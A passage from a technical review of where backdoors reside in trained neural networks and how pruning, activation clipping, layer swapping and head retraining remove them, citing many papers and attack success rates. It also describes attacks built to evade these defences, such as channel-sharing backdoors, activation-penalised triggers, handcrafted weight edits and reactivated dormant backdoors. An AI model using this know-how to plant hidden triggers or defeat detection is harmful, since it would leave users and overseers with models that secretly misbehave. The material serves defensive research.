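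For ordinary patch triggers, the data therefore better support the view that the trigger adds a signal than the view that it removes the object's features. Some attacks work only if the object's signal survives. Gu and colleagues trained a digit classifier to raise its answer by one whenever the trigger appeared, so that a triggered 3 became a 4 and a triggered 9 became a 0. The classifier gave the attacker's intended answer on more than 99% of triggered images, which would be impossible if the trigger erased the digit's signal.

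A fixed set of additions to the class scores cannot explain this behaviour either. By the 2τ argument, the additions would have to favour 1 over 0, 2 over 1 and so on up to 9 over 8, and then also 0 over 9, which is impossible. The network must therefore combine the trigger with the digit before the final scores. Clipping still worked against a similar attack on CIFAR-10, in which a patch moved every class to the next. Wang and colleagues reduced its ASR from 99.73% to 3.51%, and true-class accuracy rose to 82.78%. Large activations can thus be necessary for a backdoor without fully explaining how it works.

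### Backdoors as hyperplanes

In *Neural Network Trojans Analysis and Mitigation from the Input Domain*, Wang and colleagues describe a backdoor by the region of input space that leads to the target class. A patch fixes the values of certain pixels and leaves the rest free. On a CIFAR-10 image, a patch of 3 by 3 pixels fixes 27 of the 3,072 numbers. All images with the patch therefore lie on a flat slice through the space of possible images, which the paper calls a hyperplane.

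The paper proves that a backdoor is "complete" (the trigger works on every image) and "accurate" (no other pattern works) exactly when this slice is the only region that triggers it. Real backdoors meet these conditions only approximately. The result follows almost directly from the definitions and explains little about how the network produces such a region.

The paper attributes this to ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero between layers. If the trigger keeps the relevant units above zero, that part of the network behaves like a linear function, and the trigger's contribution adds to the object's. The clearest supporting measurements come from the ResNet-18 mentioned earlier, in which training had confined the backdoor to chosen neurons.

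Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, apply the idea to features instead of pixels. Their hyperplane is the set of feature vectors in which a small group of units takes particular values, whatever the other units do:

H = {a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t}

Here a is the list of features, m marks the units in the group, t gives their values, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The formula can describe triggers that look different in every image if they all produce the same values in the marked units.

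The researchers trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s with six attacks, including a patch, a colour filter, a warp and an input-specific trigger. They then selected the 3% of neurons in the last convolutional layer that mattered most to the backdoor. For each attack, most triggered images produced a similar overall activation in these neurons, and clean images did not. Some of this similarity is unsurprising, because the researchers chose the neurons for their importance to the backdoor. The plots also show more clearly that triggered images share a signal than that the signal is unusually large, since similar activations aren't necessarily large.

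They also reversed the sign of the activations in the units their method identified. With ten clean images per class, this lowered the average ASR to 0.26% and left clean accuracy nearly unchanged, so the units were important to the backdoor. But reversing the sign is a stronger intervention than removing the trigger's signal, because it turns evidence for the target class into evidence against it.

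### Faint, warped and input-specific triggers

One objection is that an invisible trigger should not need a huge activation, and results for the chessboard trigger support this. Its activations were only slightly higher than those of clean images, and the first clipping rule barely affected it on CIFAR-10. On German traffic signs, in a different network, the same rule lowered the chessboard's attack success rate only from 99.8% to 78.2%, while the rate for a blended patch fell from 100% to 1.5%.

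But some triggers that are hard to see can still be found in the activations. WaNet warps the whole image slightly, and the input-specific attack generates a different pattern for each image. Clipping reduced the ASR of both attacks to below 5% in the table above, so they apparently depended on activations above the normal range. The *MM-BD* detector also found all ten WaNet backdoors and eight of the ten input-specific backdoors it tested.

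The same kind of trigger may have a single dominant unit in one network but not in another. In tests by Wang and colleagues, ABS, which looks for such units, found seven of ten WaNet backdoors in digit classifiers and five of ten in traffic-sign classifiers.

Wang and colleagues compared each image's lead in the original network with its lead after clipping. Clipping often reduced the lead of chessboard images unusually far, even when it didn't change the predicted class. A defence that flags such drops and then rules out the original network's prediction lowered the chessboard's ASR to 0.45%.

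Attackers can also try to keep activations normal. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes two attacks, Adap-blend and Adap-patch, that make triggered features harder to distinguish from clean ones. Both attacks include some triggered training images with correct labels, vary the trigger during training, and use a stronger version of it in the actual attack. The paper points out that a backdoor must still change the network's weights, even if it is hard to detect in the features. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) likewise argues that an attack that looks inconspicuous by one measure can be clearly detectable by another.

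Wang and colleagues tested a direct way to evade the clipping defence. They gave the attacker full control over training and full knowledge of the defence, and added a penalty whenever a patch trigger pushed an activation above the defender's limits. Without clipping, the attack success rate was 100% at every penalty strength. With a weak penalty, clipping reduced it to 2.48%. With a penalty twenty times as strong, clipping reduced it only to 53.08%, but the network's clean accuracy before clipping fell from 90.03% to 77.77%. In this experiment, a patch backdoor could partly work without unusually large activations, but the network lost enough accuracy that a buyer would probably notice.

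## Pruning and repairing channels

Pruning a channel fixes its output at zero, or at another constant, for every image, whereas activation clipping only limits how strongly the channel can respond. If the trigger stops working after pruning and the network still recognises ordinary images, the backdoor depended on at least some of the pruned channels. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to find those channels indirectly.

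### Removing the channels that clean images leave quiet

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) observed in *Fine-Pruning* that triggers often activate units that stay inactive on clean images. They recorded the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer on clean images, then removed the channels one by one, starting with the least active. They stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by about 4 points. In the full method, they then fine-tuned the pruned network on clean data.

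The experiments covered three backdoored networks. A pair of sunglasses made the face recogniser identify anyone as one chosen person. A noise pattern made the speech recogniser report each spoken digit as one higher. The Post-it note attack on the traffic-sign detector counted any wrong class as a success, so the figures for that network give the share of its accuracy lost to the trigger.

| Network | No defence | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
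|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The combined method lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Liu and colleagues use the gradient argument to explain why fine-tuning alone is weak. However, fine-tuning alone did remove the backdoor from the face network, even though the backdoor channels were clearly visible in the activations.

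In the speech network, the last convolutional layer feeds directly into the head, so pruning that layer is equivalent to changing the head. Setting a channel to zero has exactly the same effect as setting to zero every head weight that multiplies it. The pruning result therefore also proves that some head, on the unchanged trunk, would lower the ASR to 13% and reduce accuracy by about 4 points.

### When the backdoor shares its channels

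Liu and colleagues then designed an attack against their own pruning method. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its least active channels, and retrains the rest on poisoned data, so the backdoor has to use the same channels as ordinary recognition. The attacker then puts the removed channels back and lowers their biases so that they stay inactive. A defender who prunes the least active channels removes only the ones the attacker put back, and the backdoor remains.

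Pruning alone failed against this attack. In the face network, clean accuracy had dropped below 23% by the time the backdoor stopped working. In the speech network, reducing the ASR to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55 percentage points. A backdoor therefore doesn't need its own channels, and low activation on clean images is not a reliable sign of a backdoor.

Pruning followed by fine-tuning still reduced the ASR to 0% for faces and speech and to 36.6% for traffic signs. Liu and colleagues argue that clean data activate the shared channels, so fine-tuning can change them. The traffic-sign results fit this explanation, because fine-tuning alone left 41.9% of the effect, compared with 92.1% for the ordinary attack. The speech results don't fit it, because fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 52%, slightly more than the 43.5% for the ordinary attack.

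### Finding channels by their sensitivity

Two later methods rank channels by how sensitive they are, not by how quiet they are. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, changed the network's weights slightly and looked for the changes that did the most damage. For a single unit, the altered output is

output = σ((1 + δ) w · h + (1 + ξ) b)

Here h is the output of the previous layer, w and b are the unit's weights and constant, and σ is the non-linear function. Both δ and ξ can range from −ε to ε, so with ε = 0.4 a unit's weights can grow or shrink by up to 40%. An optimiser chooses δ and ξ for all units together to maximise the loss on clean images.

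Under these changes, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean network did, mostly by assigning images to the target class, even though no image carried a trigger. Wu and Wang attribute this to backdoor units that are close to zero on clean images but can be activated without the trigger by larger weights or a larger constant. They also ruled out class imbalance as the cause. Their patch attack left the target class with 7,250 training images and every other class with 4,750, but a clean network trained on equally unbalanced data was barely more sensitive to the changes than an ordinary clean network.

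To choose the units to remove, Wu and Wang give each one a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and minimise

α × loss(m w, b) + (1 − α) × max loss((m + δ) w, (1 + ξ) b)

Both losses use clean images, and the maximum is over all allowed values of δ and ξ. The first term keeps the network accurate. The second lowers the masks of units whose disturbance would cause many errors. The optimiser alternates between finding harmful changes and adjusting the masks. Afterwards, the defender removes every unit with a mask below 0.2 and leaves all other weights unchanged.

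With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images and α = 0.2, this reduced the ASR of a ResNet-18 to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 3.98% for the sixth. Clean accuracy fell by 1.47 points on average. With the same images, Fine-Pruning left the ASR at 65.39% for a blended trigger.

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, needed no images at all. They reasoned that a small trigger can flip the answer only if some channels react strongly to small changes in the input. The Lipschitz constant of a function g measures this. It is the smallest number L for which

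‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. Computing it exactly for a channel deep in a network is hard, but the weights give an upper limit. For channel k in layer ℓ,

L ≤ s(W_k,ℓ) × s(W_ℓ−1) × … × s(W_1)

where s(W) is the largest factor by which the weights W can lengthen a vector. The ReLU function between layers adds nothing to the product, because it never increases a difference. All channels in a layer share every factor except the first, so comparing them only requires s(W_k,ℓ), which Zheng and colleagues approximate from the channel's kernel and the normalisation step after it. They remove a channel if this value exceeds

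average for the layer + u × standard deviation for the layer

with u = 3 on CIFAR-10. If the values in a layer average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, every channel above 1.6 goes.

To check that these are the right channels, Zheng and colleagues measured each channel's trigger-activated change, which is the average size of the difference between its outputs for an image with and without the trigger. In a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor, a few channels in some layers changed far more than the rest, and most of them also had abnormally high Lipschitz values.

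Removing the high-value channels lowered the average ASR over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.72% to 2.81% and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.67 points. The ASR was at most about 10% at each poisoning rate tested (1%, 5% and 10%). The method changes only convolutional layers, so the head still had all its old weights when the trigger stopped working.

### How many channels, and in which layers

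The number of removed channels is by itself a poor measure of a backdoor's size. Liu and colleagues had to remove between 68% and 82% of the channels in the last convolutional layer before the ASR dropped sharply. In the speech network, where that layer has 256 channels, this would be 174 to 210 channels. But the first channels they removed had responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so only some of the total belonged to the backdoor.

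Wu and Wang pruned across all layers, removing 233 of the 4,810 units (just under 5%) in a ResNet-18 with a blended backdoor. The network has 4,800 channels in its trunk and ten class outputs in its head. Removing a class output would have lowered accuracy by about ten points, but accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, so all the removed units must have been in the trunk.

Which channels the method removed mattered more than how many. With a smaller limit on the weight changes (ε = 0.1), it removed 159 channels and left an attack success rate of 65.19%. With the original limit but ten optimisation steps per round instead of one, it removed 296 channels and still left a rate of 31.34%, because the longer search had made too many ordinary channels look suspicious.

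Wu and Wang also compared the trunk and the head directly, in a digit classifier with two convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and an output layer. Before pruning, the ASR was 99.99% and clean accuracy was 99.34%.

| Where they pruned | Units removed | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 8 of 560 | 0.32% | 99.22% |
| Convolutional layers only | 2 of 48 | 0.43% | 99.04% |
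| Fully connected layer only | 150 of 512 | 4.42% | 92.48% |

The two convolutional channels were in the second layer. Wu and Wang suggest that the units most involved in a simple trigger tend to be in the shallower layers. That would explain why removing two channels worked so much better than removing 150 fully connected units.

Even so, pruning the fully connected layer did suppress most of the backdoor. The second convolutional layer is the last one before the head, so, as in the speech network, cutting the head's connections to those two channels and adjusting its constants would have worked just as well. The comparison shows that the trigger's signal was concentrated in two channels when it left the trunk and spread over many units afterwards. It does not rule out that the head helped link the signal to the target class.

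Pruning can also work in networks without convolutional layers. In a network with only fully connected layers, Wu and Wang pruned 560 of 2,000 units and reduced the ASR from 100% to 1.93%, though clean accuracy fell from 98.08% to 93.86%.

The Lipschitz method's threshold limits how many channels it can remove. In any set of values, fewer than one in ten can lie more than three standard deviations above the average. With u = 3, the method can therefore remove at most 6 channels from a layer of 64 and 51 from a layer of 512. It applies the threshold to each layer separately, so it cannot show that one layer holds more of the backdoor than another.

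### Resetting weights and repairing the network

Removing a whole channel also removes whatever it contributes to ordinary recognition. In 2024, Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, tried to reduce this damage by resetting individual weights. They first make the network forget its task by training it to *increase* the loss on clean images until accuracy falls to 10%. For each unit, they then add up how far its weights have moved:

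change = Σ |weight after unlearning − weight before|

Units that changed a lot during unlearning on clean images also changed a lot when the researchers made the network unlearn triggered images, which a defender could not do. Clean-image unlearning mainly raised the units' activations on triggered images and had little effect on their activations on clean ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that training most easily modifies units that respond strongly to the trigger.

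They then return to the original backdoored network, select the 15% of units with the largest total change, and zero the 70% of those units' weights that changed most. In tests with four attacks, this brought the ASR to 0% but left clean accuracy at 81% to 83%, so the network needed repair. Ordinary fine-tuning restored accuracy to about 91% but also brought back part of the backdoor, raising the ASR to between 1.69% and 7.6%, even though it used only clean images. The remaining weights, or the direction in which clean training pulled the reset ones, must have preserved some of the original link between the trigger and the target label.

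Lin and colleagues reduced this return by penalizing large gradients during fine-tuning. The ASR stayed between 1.37% and 2.64% at similar accuracy. The method was less effective when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the data, possibly because the backdoor units stood out less during unlearning.

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate the trigger's displacement in the features that enter the final layer. For each class k, they look for the shortest vector s that, when added to the features of every clean image, makes the head choose k:

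minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (φ(x) + s) ≥ 0

for every other class j and every clean image x. Training with a trigger tends to bring the target class's boundary closer to the other classes, so the target should need an unusually short vector. On CIFAR-10, the length for the target class was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations below the average for all classes, depending on the attack. In a clean network, the shortest was 1.48 below.

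In the dog-and-cat example, the trigger adds (0, 0, 10) to the features of a dog. The shortest vector that turns the clean dog into a cat is (−1.33, 1.33, 1.33), which includes the trigger channel but changes the two animal channels just as much. Because the calculation uses the head's weights, it finds the direction to which the head is most sensitive, which may differ from the direction in which the trigger moves the features. In the CIFAR-10 networks, however, Iwahana and colleagues found that the two directions were strongly correlated.

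To repair the network, they fine-tune it on

loss(φ(x)) + β × loss(φ(x) + s)

with the correct label in both terms and s computed for the target class. The second term supplies what clean images lack. Adding s makes the trigger channel active on an image with a correct label, so training can now weaken its link to the target. The trunk trains at the same time, so the method's success does not show which of the two parts had to change.

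### Why the same method succeeds in one test and fails in another

The pruning methods did much worse in later tests than in the papers that introduced them. These are average attack success rates after each defence:

| Method | CIFAR-10, method's own paper | CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Iwahana and colleagues | Traffic signs, Iwahana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | – | 54.67% | 19.57% | 65.36% |
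| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.15% | 36.53% | 49.34% | 59.39% |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | 2.81% | 78.01% | 29.33% | 51.96% |
| Unlearning weight changes | 2.18% | 2.18% | 47.38% | 74.99% |
| Latent-change reconstruction | 2.43% | – | 2.43% | 2.39% |

The sets of attacks and the triggers differ between the papers. Wu and Wang's blended trigger was random noise, and their method reduced its ASR to 0.46%. In both later papers, the blended trigger was a Hello Kitty picture, and the same method left the ASR at 84.90% and 91.12%.

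The results also depend on the architecture. Lin and colleagues used a variant of ResNet-18 in which normalisation comes before each convolution, and they suggest that the Lipschitz method failed because its calculation is designed for the usual order, with normalisation after convolution. On VGG19-BN, Adversarial Neuron Pruning left a lower average ASR than Lin and colleagues' own method (0.93% against 5.06%) but reduced clean accuracy more.

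In the last two columns, the poor results for unlearning weight changes come from a modified version of the method. Iwahana and colleagues replaced its special fine-tuning with ordinary fine-tuning because the special version had reduced accuracy too much in their networks.

An average can also hide cases where pruning destroyed the classifier. After Lipschitz pruning, one network with a warp trigger had an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10.23%. It assigned almost every image to the target class, with or without a trigger, so its ASR no longer measured the backdoor.

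Latent-change reconstruction was the most consistent of the five, but two methods that do not try to identify backdoor units did slightly better on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The 2023 sharpness-aware fine-tuning method left an average ASR of 2.02%, and a method that trains on artificial image perturbations left 1.14%. On a larger ResNet-50, latent-change reconstruction did best, leaving 1.73%. Feature Shift Tuning left 39.93% on the ResNet-18, though it did far better in its designers' tests. A defender can therefore suppress a backdoor without first finding its channels, and a method that searches for them may miss them.

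### What pruning shows about location

Pruning is more specific than retraining the trunk under a frozen random head, which changes all of the trunk's weights at once. When removing a small group of channels stops the trigger from working and leaves accuracy nearly intact, the backdoor depended on something in that group. This is good evidence that the backdoors depended on the trunk in the ResNet-18s that Wu and Wang, and Zheng and colleagues, pruned successfully.

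The evidence applies to the 233 removed channels as a group. Perhaps twenty of them carried the trigger's signal and the rest were harmless. Testing this would require restoring the channels one at a time, or removing random groups of the same size for comparison.

Channels that are necessary for a backdoor may not be sufficient for it, because later weights have to connect them to the target class. A test of sufficiency would set the chosen channels to their triggered values on images without a trigger and check whether the network predicts the target class. The *UNICORN* experiment, which held the backdoor units at their triggered values, came much closer to this than any pruning test.

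Successful pruning also doesn't rule out a role for the head, as the stop-sign example showed, because a backdoor can be disabled by cutting its path from the image to the class score at any point. Failed pruning is even harder to interpret, since the backdoor may share channels with normal recognition or the ranking may have picked the wrong channels.

### Dormant backdoors

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, found that even after a defence reduces a backdoored network's ASR almost to zero, the network can still respond internally to triggered images much as it did before the defence.

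The ASR can fall to zero because later layers have stopped using the trigger's signal, even if earlier layers still produce it. Such a network is safer than before, but it is misleading to call its backdoor removed, particularly if someone plans to train the network further or put a new head on it. In Lin and colleagues' work, the backdoor partly returned during fine-tuning on clean data, which shows that it can return without further action by an attacker. A stronger test of removal would compare the network's internal response to the trigger with that of a network trained without poisoned data, and measure the ASR again after further training.

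## Swapping layers, and backdoors that do sit in the head

Pruning removes channels from a backdoored network, while layer substitution replaces a whole layer with the same layer from a clean network. Substitution can also put backdoored layers into a clean network to test whether they carry the backdoor. In several tested networks, the layer that mattered most was in the head, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that backdoors sit only in the convolutional layers.

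### How layer substitution works

Zhuang, Yu and colleagues devised the method in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023) for federated learning, where many users jointly train one model, each on their own data. They train a network on clean images until it stops improving, then train a copy of it on poisoned data until the copy has learned the backdoor.

Because the backdoored network starts from the clean one, most channels probably still have similar functions in both, so a layer from one can work inside the other. Two networks trained from different random weights would usually have their channels in different orders, so swapping layers between them would damage both.

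The researchers then swap layers in both directions:

- **Clean layers into the backdoored network.** They replace one layer at a time and record how far the ASR falls. A large fall means that the backdoor needed that layer's poisoned weights.
- **Backdoored layers into the clean network.** They start with the layer that caused the largest fall and keep adding the next one on the list. They stop when the clean network's ASR reaches 95% of the backdoored network's.

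If the backdoored network has an ASR of 98%, for example, the copying stops when the ASR reaches 93.1%. Zhuang and colleagues call the copied layers "backdoor-critical". Together these layers are enough to create the backdoor in a clean network, but some may be unnecessary because the procedure never removes a layer it has added.

### Which layers mattered

| Network and data | Trigger | Critical layers |
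|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, Fashion-MNIST | Small square | Only the weights of the first fully connected layer |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square, apple or watermark | A few layers, always including the final linear layer |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Colour filter | Three convolutional layers |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Dynamic pattern made by a generator network | Seventeen layers |

Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The network trained on it has two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer with 128 units and an output layer. Replacing any layer of the backdoored network with its clean counterpart left the ASR about as high as before, except when the layer was the first fully connected one. Copying that layer's weights into the clean network was enough to give it the backdoor, but copying all the other backdoored layers together was not. Zhuang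 and colleagues got the same result when they moved the trigger to other parts of the image.

The clean convolutional layers must therefore already have responded to the square strongly enough for the poisoned fully connected layer to detect it. The output layer's poisoned weights made no difference either, so the first fully connected layer must have turned the trigger into activations that a clean output layer classifies as the target class.

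Replacing only the output layer of this network would therefore probably leave the backdoor working, even though the decisive weights were in the head.

Zhuang and colleagues' percentages for the ResNet-18 imply a total of 41 layers, which fits 20 convolutions, 20 normalisation steps and one linear layer. Patch-like triggers needed about 9% of these layers, the colour filter 7% and the dynamic trigger 41%. The colour filter is the clearest case of a backdoor that depended on convolutional layers and not on the head. For the three patch-like triggers, the set of layers varied with the trigger's shape but always included the final linear layer.

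The number of critical layers also depended on training settings. At a learning rate of 0.01, it rose from seven after 20 epochs to ten after 50, but at a rate of 0.1 it stayed at four or five. Starting from different initial weights made little difference.

Zhuang and colleagues found that later layers were more likely to be critical. They suggest that early layers detect simple features such as edges, which later layers combine into objects. Wu and Wang had suggested the opposite for simple triggers, after finding that removing two convolutional channels disabled the backdoor in a small digit classifier. Both findings can be true, because removing a channel cuts the trigger's path no matter which layer links the trigger to the target class, whereas a clean replacement layer may still pass the trigger's signal on.

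The critical layers also differ between kinds of network. In several larger convolutional networks, they were mostly convolutional, together with one fully connected layer. In BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT, which classified film reviews, they were mainly in the attention blocks near the output, and the final linear layer was not critical.

### Why a clean head can work where a retrained head fails

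Swapping a clean final layer into a ResNet-18 weakened backdoors that use patch triggers. But Min and colleagues found that retraining the final layer on clean images had no effect on the backdoor at low poisoning rates. No experiment has applied both tests to the same network, so the explanation here is an inference from how the two tests work.

Swapping in a clean head can remove a link between the trigger and the target class that retraining leaves in place. The clean head got its weights before any triggered image entered the training data, so it never learned that link. A head retrained from its old weights starts with the link and may keep it.

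A short derivation shows what each swap removes. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, analyse a network with two layers and no non-linear function between them. If W₁ and W₂ are the clean weights of the two layers, and ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the changes made by poisoned training, the output is

(W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁)x = W₂W₁x + (W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁)x

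The first term on the right is the clean network's output, and the rest is the backdoor. If the first layer stands for the trunk and the second for the head, swapping in a clean head sets ΔW₂ to zero and leaves only W₂ΔW₁ of the backdoor, while swapping in a clean trunk sets ΔW₁ to zero and leaves only ΔW₂W₁. Either swap removes the product ΔW₂ΔW₁.

The dog-and-cat classifier illustrates all three terms. Its channels are dog, cat and trigger, and the clean head has weights (1, 0, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1, 0) for "cat". The table shows the features of a dog image with the trigger, and the classifier's answer after each swap.

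| Main term | Features from clean trunk | Features from backdoored trunk | Head's trigger weight for "cat" | Answer with a clean head | Answer with a clean trunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₂ΔW₁ | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 9, 0) | stays 0 | cat | dog |
| ΔW₂W₁ | (4, 0, 10) | (4, 0, 10) | rises to 1 | dog | cat |
| ΔW₂ΔW₁ | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 10) | rises to 1 | dog | dog |

In the top row, the trigger produces the same features as a cat, so the backdoor depends only on the trunk. The colour filter on ResNet-18 behaved this way, which suggests that the filtered images had features that a clean head already associated with the target class. In the middle row, a clean trunk already detects the trigger, and only the head has to learn to map it to the target class. The five-layer network fits this row if its whole head counts as the second layer.

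In the bottom row, the trunk learns to detect the trigger and the head learns to use that detection, so the backdoor needs both changes. The patch triggers on ResNet-18 fit this row best, since their critical layers usually included the final layer and some earlier ones. Li and colleagues leave the product term out of their analysis because it was small in their tests. It may not be small for a backdoor that relies on a newly learned trigger channel, because the backdoor's entire effect in this example comes from the product.

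If retraining the old head fails to remove the backdoor, the defender still can't tell which of these three cases applies. Swapping layers with a matching clean network can show which one it is, but a defender who downloads a backdoored network rarely has a clean match.

The backdoors may also have differed. Zhuang and colleagues added theirs to a network that had already learned good features, so the poisoned training may not have had to change the trunk much. When triggered images are in the data from the start of training, the trunk can develop features around the trigger. The *Trap and Replace* experiments support this, because some of the backdoors kept working with a fresh fully connected layer. The swapping and retraining results may therefore conflict partly because of the test and partly because of how the network learned the backdoor.

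### Limits of the swap test

Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, repeated the layer-swapping procedure on the same three architectures (the five-layer network, ResNet-18 and VGG19). They report that putting backdoored layers into a clean network often lowered both its ordinary accuracy and the ASR, because each layer had been trained on the outputs of different earlier layers. Training the inserted layers a little further, with the others frozen, was meant to correct this mismatch.

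This weakens both halves of the test. A backdoored layer might carry an important part of the backdoor and still look harmless in a clean network, and a clean layer might lower the ASR in a backdoored network simply by disrupting the network in general. Zhuang and colleagues rank layers by the ASR alone, so a large fall in ASR is more convincing when clean accuracy stays high after the swap.

Foroughi and colleagues also state that the critical layers generally stay the same during federated training. Their evidence is indirect, since they measured how well an attack worked when it reused an older list of layers, and they give no results for individual layers. Zhuang and colleagues ran a similar test and found that using the first round's list throughout reduced the attack's success rate to 37.9%. The critical layers may therefore be stable over a few rounds but change between early and late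 training.

Layers also differ greatly in size, which can make comparisons between them misleading. In the five-layer network, the first fully connected layer holds more than 98% of the weights, so replacing it changes almost the whole network. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) gives another example, using a defence that edits the weights of small, backdoored trainable additions to a language model. Editing only the fully connected blocks reduced the ASR to 0%, while editing only the attention blocks left it at 46.2%. But the first edit was about seven times as large, so the difference does not show that the backdoor was in the fully connected blocks.

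When all the edits had the same total size, editing the fully connected blocks left an ASR of 30.4%, while editing the last third of the layers, whatever their type, left 12.5%. Editing only the early layers raised the ASR from 60.4% to 70.8%, so a partial edit can make a backdoor stronger.

Size cannot explain the result for ResNet-18, however, because its final layer is tiny but was still critical for every patch-like trigger. The ResNet-18 result is therefore better evidence that the head plays a role than the more striking result from the five-layer network.

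There is some evidence against the idea of a small set of critical layers. Li and colleagues defend against backdoors by combining modules from two or more networks, all of which may be backdoored. They argue that each backdoor usually depends on particular modules, but that these modules rarely match across backdoored networks, so combining the networks breaks each backdoor's path. On CIFAR-10, they mixed two image networks built from attention layers, one with a patch backdoor and one with a backdoor triggered by a physical object. The ASR fell to about 18.5% for both triggers, compared with about 39.6% when they averaged the two networks' weights.

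In a language model with 144 modules, however, three mixing plans found by separate searches agreed on only 10 positions. No part of the network appeared more consistently than any other. Li and colleagues conclude that the defence works through broad disruption rather than by replacing a few critical layers. This is compatible with backdoors being in different places in different networks, but it does not show where any particular backdoor is.

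The type of behaviour may also matter. In 2023, Maini and colleagues used a similar replacement test on mislabelled training examples and found that no particular layers were responsible for memorising them. Zhuang and colleagues contrast this with their own result and suggest that linking one trigger to one label needs fewer weight changes than memorising many unrelated examples.

### Heads that learn the backdoor on a clean trunk

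Layer substitution gives only indirect evidence of the head's role, because every layer of the network could change during training. A more direct test is to freeze a clean trunk and train only the head on poisoned data. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) did this in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, using an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet. They trained a new final layer to distinguish two kinds of object, on data in which the poisoned images had correct labels and no visible trigger.

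With a head trained on clean data, the classifier recognised 98.7% of the triggered images correctly. With a head trained on the poisoned data, it recognised 43.7% of them, although its accuracy on ordinary images was 98.2%. Both classifiers had the same trunk, so the difference must have come from the head. Ordinary poisoning with visible triggers and wrong labels had almost the same effect, lowering accuracy on triggered images to 42.4%, so the head can learn a backdoor without the special poisoned images.

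In this network, training a fresh head on clean data would remove the backdoor, because that training would produce the clean classifier.

Saha and colleagues also tried training all three fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy on triggered images was 64.6%, compared with 50.4% when they trained only the last layer on similarly prepared images. Training more layers of the head weakened this backdoor, as they had expected.

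*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) seems to reach a different conclusion. It attributes the link between trigger and target class mostly to training the trunk and head together on labelled data. Its defence first trains the trunk without labels, then trains the head with them. Finally, it fine-tunes the whole network, keeping the labels that seem reliable and treating the other examples as unlabelled.

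The middle step may still help even though a head can learn a backdoor on its own. A trunk trained without the wrong labels is less likely to group triggered images together, so the head may have no clear trigger signal to use. The trunks in the successful head-only attacks did supply such a signal. This explanation is an inference. The defence also filters the data, so its success does not come from the separate training alone.

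An attacker who can edit a finished network does not need to poison its training. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* uses fully connected layers to encode the backdoor's logic and reports success rates of at least 96% on four datasets. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) proves that fully connected layers can be altered to pass a trigger's signal from one to the next until it reaches the target class. These examples show that a backdoor can sit in the head, but they are little evidence of where ordinary poisoning would put one.

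### The same behaviour in different layers

Restricting which layers an attacker can change shows where a backdoor can sit. In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) added backdoors to trained clean networks by changing a limited number of weights. In a digit classifier with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, changing only the first convolutional layer made the trigger work more than 95% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Changing any other single layer did not meet even a looser standard.

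This is nearly the reverse of the result from the five-layer network, although both networks were small and both triggers were in the bottom right corner of the image. The limit on how many weights could change explains at least part of the difference. Costales and colleagues changed up to 1,000 neighbouring weights, while Zhuang and colleagues let training change every weight. A thousand weights is enough to cover the whole first convolutional layer, which has only 800, but is just 0.03% of the large fully connected layer.

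Costales and colleagues put a backdoor in a network that predicts a car's steering angle by changing only 100 weights in a fully connected layer, the eighth of ten layers. The trigger then made the network steer the car to the right more than 90% of the time. The same method placed a backdoor in a convolutional layer of another network.

In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic version of this test on a speech model, which has an audio encoder, a language model, and a small convolutional network that connects the two. The trigger, a typewriter click, made the model either transcribe any recording as one fixed sentence or describe the speaker as angry.

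In one set of tests, the researchers trained only one part on poisoned data and kept the other two clean and frozen. In another, they took one part from a model that had learned the backdoor as a whole, froze it, and trained the other two on clean data. The table gives the success rates.

| Part | Only this part poisoned: transcription | Only this part poisoned: emotion | Reused with clean training: transcription | Reused with clean training: emotion |
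|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder | 95.9% | 90.1% | 0.0% | 63.5% |
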